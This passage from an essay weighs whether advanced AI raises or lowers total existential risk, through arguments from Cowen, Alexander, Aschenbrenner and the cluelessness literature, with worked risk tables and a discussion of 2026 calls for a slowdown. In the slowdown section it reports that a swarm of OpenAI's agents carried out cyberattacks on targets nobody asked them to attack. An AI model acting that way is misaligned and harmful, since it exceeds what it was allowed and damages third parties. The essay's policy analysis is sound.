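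His last piece of evidence is that markets are calm. He argues that traders who expected doom could profit in the meantime by betting on volatility and against shares, and few do. But a 10% risk spread over a century is only about 0.1% a year, which would be hard to detect in prices. Prices also reflect the world investors expect, which includes AI, so they don't measure how dangerous a world without it would be. And people who worry about AI may still invest in it, because they can expect it to make a great deal of money for years before it does any great harm. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says that the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

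### Why uncertainty isn't reassuring

Cowen had made a more sweeping argument in March 2023, in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution that The Free Press later reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). He observes that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific future, including extinction by AI, is a distant possibility. He thinks people who keep arguing about such futures become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together. He concludes that society should go ahead with AI.

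Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* replies to this earlier post, not to the November column. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea how something will go, it will be fine. If astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what would happen next, and nobody would find that uncertainty comforting.

Alexander looks for a better version of the argument, such as that extinction should start with a low probability because things very rarely kill all of humanity. But that probability depends on the comparison. None of a hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. By his account, about a dozen human species gave rise to more intelligent successors that wiped them out, which suggests a rate near 100%. Another version gives extinction a 1% chance because it is only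 one of a hundred possible outcomes, but then the estimated risk from the starship would fall whenever someone thought of another thing the aliens might want.

He adds that complete uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. His own estimate of 33% for extinction by AI is based on thinking about the particular case, and he asks Cowen to do the same. The 50% rule also shows why ignorance can't justify alarm either. It gives 50% for "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" and the same for "AI will prevent an existential catastrophe that would otherwise have happened". Someone who knows nothing about the sign of AI's net effect therefore has no reason to expect total risk to rise or to fall.

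Cowen has another reason for going ahead with AI. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so a society that declines AI may face the upheaval without getting anything in return. This is a sensible claim about the baseline, but it requires some estimate of how dangerous the upheaval would be without AI, which radical agnosticism rules out.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner accepts that society is going ahead with AI and asks how it should respond. He compares the choice between shutting AI down and simply letting it proceed to the choice in 2020 between permanent lockdown and letting Covid-19 spread. The better course then was to develop vaccines as fast as possible and take precautions in the meantime. For AI, he wants a huge research effort on controlling advanced systems, with independent auditors testing each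 powerful model before its release. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next twenty years.

He also challenges Cowen's agnosticism by pointing to its record. A year earlier, Cowen had been just as sceptical that anyone could forecast progress in AI, and the people who forecast it correctly are often the ones now worried about controlling it. This is some evidence that they understand the technology. But they can check forecasts of AI progress against a new model every few months, while nobody has been able to check a prediction of extinction, so success at forecasting progress doesn't guarantee success at forecasting extinction. The 5% estimate also covers only the danger from AI, so it doesn't show whether AI would prevent more danger than it caused.

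### The case that nobody can know

When McAleese proposed studying how the timing of superintelligence affects existential risk, a reviewer was "somewhat concerned" that the project was intractable, especially for a short piece of research. McAleese later said the reviewer thought it almost impossible to make progress with so many factors at play. He went ahead, but the reviewer's concern was reasonable, because McAleese's conclusion about delay depends on a guess that each year of safety research removes one percentage point of risk.

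Under deep uncertainty, the evidence doesn't settle even roughly which probabilities to use. An insurer is in a better position, because it knows roughly how many houses burn down each year even when it can't tell whether a particular house will. Philosophers call a related problem cluelessness. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with a person who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when the two of them, and the people they pass, get where they are going. It therefore changes which children some of these people conceive, and everything those children and their descendants do. These later effects are much larger than the effect of the help itself.

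The effects don't cancel out, either. If each effect is equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total after 10,000 effects will be about 80 units from zero on average. But before the act, the helper has no reason to think that helping will lead to better children than walking on. Greaves argues that the helper can therefore treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so they drop out of the expected value and only the help counts. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves thinks is harmless.

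Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. AI fits this description because it could help defenders detect and treat an engineered disease, but it could also help attackers design one. Nobody can assume that these possibilities cancel out, because each has its own causes and evidence.

Suppose that without advanced AI, existential risk this century would be 8%. With it, AI itself adds a 2% risk. Then either AI favours defenders and the other risks fall to 2%, or it favours attackers and they rise to 12%. The net effect depends on how likely it is to favour defenders:

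| Chance that AI favours defenders | Expected risk from other sources | Total risk with AI | Net effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.0% | 9.8% | +1.8 |
| 55% | 6.5% | 8.4% | +0.4 |
| 65% | 5.5% | 7.4% | −0.6 |
| 75% | 4.5% | 6.4% | −1.6 |

AI's net effect on the risk changes sign at about 59%. A forecaster with a long record on similar questions might be able to tell a 55% chance from a 65% one, but there are no similar questions here. If she can only narrow the chance to between 40% and 75%, she can't say whether AI raises or lowers the risk. She could take the midpoint, 57.5%, and report that AI raises it by 0.1 points, but another forecaster with a slightly higher range would report a fall.

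Some philosophers think the trouble goes further. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that the line between simple and complex cases doesn't hold, so that even everyday choices are a problem. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, bases a more radical argument on what he calls unawareness. People haven't thought of some of the consequences of their actions at all, and they understand many of the rest only in outline. His argument has three premises:

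1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideally informed version of herself would judge its total consequences to be better.
2. If her understanding of those consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni thinks people can still be guided by honesty or compassion, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He supports the third premise by citing past discoveries that reversed judgements about how to do good. The debate about AI includes some of these. For example, safety research looks protective until people realise that it makes AI easier to sell.

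DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel in expectation, because a newly discovered effect is evidence about those still undiscovered. One commenter on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* called this great news, because it means people have information about which way their estimates are wrong and can correct them. That works if the newly discovered effects are mostly good or mostly bad. For AI they have been both, so the correction could go in either direction.

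Estimating AI's net effect on existential risk is easier than making the kind of estimate DiGiovanni criticises. It requires the probability of one kind of event over a stated period, not a comparison of the value of every possible future. Unknown dangers and unknown defences still affect that probability, and they matter more over longer periods. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) models this general problem, examining how far unpredictability weakens the case for acting for the sake of the distant future. For AI, the problem affects estimates of protection more than estimates of danger, because most of the danger from the transition comes early, while most of the protection comes in later centuries, which are harder to predict.

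*The Learning Trap*, a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, accepts much of his argument about single actions but denies that it extends to policies. In its simulations, an agent that can't initially compare its options narrows eleven options to one by trying them and learning, while an agent that sticks to a default never learns enough to compare them. People can learn about AI by testing limited systems, but they can't try out an uncontrolled superintelligence and then choose again.

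### What people can learn without an estimate

Even a forecaster who can't give a figure for the net effect can often rule some answers out. AI can't reduce the other risks by more than 100%, so if AI alone is more dangerous than everything else would be without it, it raises the total however well it protects people. For smaller risks from AI, the question is how much of the other danger it would have to remove over the century to break even:

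| Risk from AI itself | If other risks would be 2% without AI | If they would be 8% | If they would be 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 49% | 12% | 4% |
| 5% | Impossible | 61% | 21% |
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible | 44% |

In the cells marked "impossible", AI raises the total whatever it does about pandemics, so nobody has to forecast that effect. In the top row, even a small net effect on the other dangers decides whether AI raises or lowers the total. Alexander's estimate of 33% would fall far below the table's last row. On his estimate, AI could lower the century's risk only if the risk without it were more than 33%, which is twice Ord's total for all dangers, including AI.

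AI that could not lower total existential risk over a short period can still lower it over a longer one. Aschenbrenner estimates the risk from AI at 5% over twenty years. If other risks would total 7.4% a century without AI, then even if it eliminated those other risks entirely, it would take about 67 years to offset the risk it added.

It also helps to know which input affects the result most. In the example with attackers and defenders, moving the chance that AI favours defenders from 40% to 75% changes the net effect by 3.4 percentage points. If that chance is instead held at 60% and AI's own risk could be anything from 0.5% to 10%, the net effect ranges from −1.5 to +7.4 points, a spread of almost nine. For someone with these ranges, research into loss of control would do more to settle the sign than research into biological defence, but it is also harder to do. Scientists can run laboratory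 trials to see how much AI helps beginners, or exercises to see how quickly AI helps a team produce a vaccine, but they have no comparable experiment for a superintelligence.

Some decisions don't depend on whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. A measure that reduces the danger from AI without increasing other dangers, or reduces other dangers without increasing the danger from AI, lowers the total either way. For example, a government deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA is comparing two worlds that both contain AI, one with screening and one without. It can be confident that screening reduces the risk without knowing whether AI does.

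### Protective technologies first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, applies this idea to the order of inventions. Suppose that a tool for designing deadly viruses will arrive in 2032 and a vaccine system that can defeat them in 2040. If each year between the two carries a 0.2% existential risk, the eight-year gap adds about 1.6 percentage points. Getting the vaccine system three years earlier or delaying the design tool by three years would remove about 0.6 of those points, and we can calculate this without knowing AI's net effect.

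It is hard to know which technologies are protective. Many people who worry about AI would rank research on aligning it with human goals first. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, supports a pause in AI development but wants less of this research. Shapira interviewed him in June 2026 for *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. Casper worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI while everyone else grows weaker. A superintelligence that reliably serves its creators' goals makes that outcome easier to reach. So whether alignment research lowers total risk depends on how the danger of takeover by AI compares with the danger of takeover by its owners, and that comparison is nearly as uncertain as whether AI raises or lowers the total.

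This objection limits the principle but doesn't defeat it, because the uncertainty is much smaller for some technologies than for others. There are few ways a wastewater monitor could cause an existential catastrophe, but several ways a general method for making AI obedient could. The principle is therefore most useful for narrow tools whose effects people already understand, and least useful for choosing between approaches to superintelligence.

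It also needs agreement among developers, which speeding up a vaccine does not, because a single developer who wrongly thinks a technology is safe can build it even if all the others hold back. If ten laboratories independently consider a technology that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will build it. In a discussion of his report, McAleese raised this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, as an obstacle to holding back dangerous inventions.

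### If nobody is going to stop AI

In the November 2023 column, Cowen proposes asking what people should do, given that they aren't going to stop AI, instead of asking for the probability of doom. He answers that they should make AI better, safer and more likely to lower risks. He still thought AI would be hard to stop in August 2026, when he answered "Not much" to a friend who asked what could stop it or significantly slow it down.

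For most people, the comparison with a world without AI has no bearing on what they should do. A safety researcher, a hospital or a small country can't decide whether advanced AI will exist, and it exists in every future open to them.

It is less suitable for a government that hosts the leading companies, or for the companies themselves, because they can affect the pace. Slowing AI by a year is also a change at the margin. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive eventually can still ask whether a delay would lower total risk, which depends mainly on how fast the extra time would reduce the danger from AI. Cowen's confidence may also be self-fulfilling, since people who believe that restraint is hopeless won't attempt it. Aschenbrenner recalls that in March 2020 the German health minister first saw no need to act on Covid-19 because it wasn't a worry, and about two days later saw no need to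 act because it was inevitable.

A coordinated slowdown may be worth attempting even if it is unlikely to work. If it had a 10% chance of success, and success would lower existential risk by two percentage points, the attempt would lower risk by 0.2 points on average, before counting any harm from failure. A failed attempt could push research into secret programmes or give a less careful rival the lead.

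In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026), his two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, then joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. Mint's *Viral* notes that he is not asking for a complete stop or a ban on training new models.

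The Irish Times column supports him, arguing that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. Ignorance alone doesn't justify this, because the risks of a world without AI are also partly unknown. A better reason is that people can launch an AI later but may be unable to undo a launch. Suppose that launching now is equally likely to add six percentage points to the century's risk or to remove six, and that five years of testing would show which. Waiting would lose 0.3 points of protection if the AI were good, but would prevent the launch if it were bad. On average, the total would be 2.85 points lower than with an immediate launch. The case for a pause depends on what people would learn during it, because if the testing revealed nothing and the launch went ahead anyway, waiting would raise the total by 0.15 points.

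Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points to a 1975 conference at Asilomar, which did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety, but adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back as scientific ones sometimes do. *FP Week in Review* doubts that companies would slow down without the American government, or that the government could manage a slowdown given its political divisions and competition with China. It also mentions a letter in which more than a thousand people in the industry asked Washington to help set the pace.

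Some evidence suggests that governments can act when they choose to. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to ban Anthropic's Claude Fable model. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira says the government acted clumsily and for bad motives, but welcomes the ban as proof that the government can pause AI. The ban is weaker evidence than that, because blocking one company's product is much easier than stopping research in several countries at once, but it counts against the claim that nothing can be done.

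The case for a pause also depends on its timing. Aschenbrenner opposed the six-month pause proposed in 2023. He expected companies to spend the time preparing larger training runs, and thought the field of safety research was too small to benefit. He also feared that pausing over a false alarm would use up a measure that might work only once. He would support a pause after a disaster comparable to the September 11 attacks, or after credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe, once there was enough safety research to make use of the time. The attacks by OpenAI's agents were a warning and fell well short of either, but they make his conditions look closer to being met than they did in 2023.

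Cowen's strongest practical objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. How strong this objection is depends on how far ahead the leading companies are. A company with a twelve-month lead could spend six of those months on safety and still be first, and Alberto believes that Chinese developers are a long way behind. A longer pause would need an agreement, with some way to detect cheating.

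*What if we just didn't build AGI* goes further and argues that people should stop treating human-level AI as inevitable and consider refusing to build it. Refusal is possible in principle but far more demanding than a pause, because it has to last much longer. An international agreement with a 3% chance of breaking down each year would have a 94% chance of lasting two years but only a 5% chance of lasting a century.
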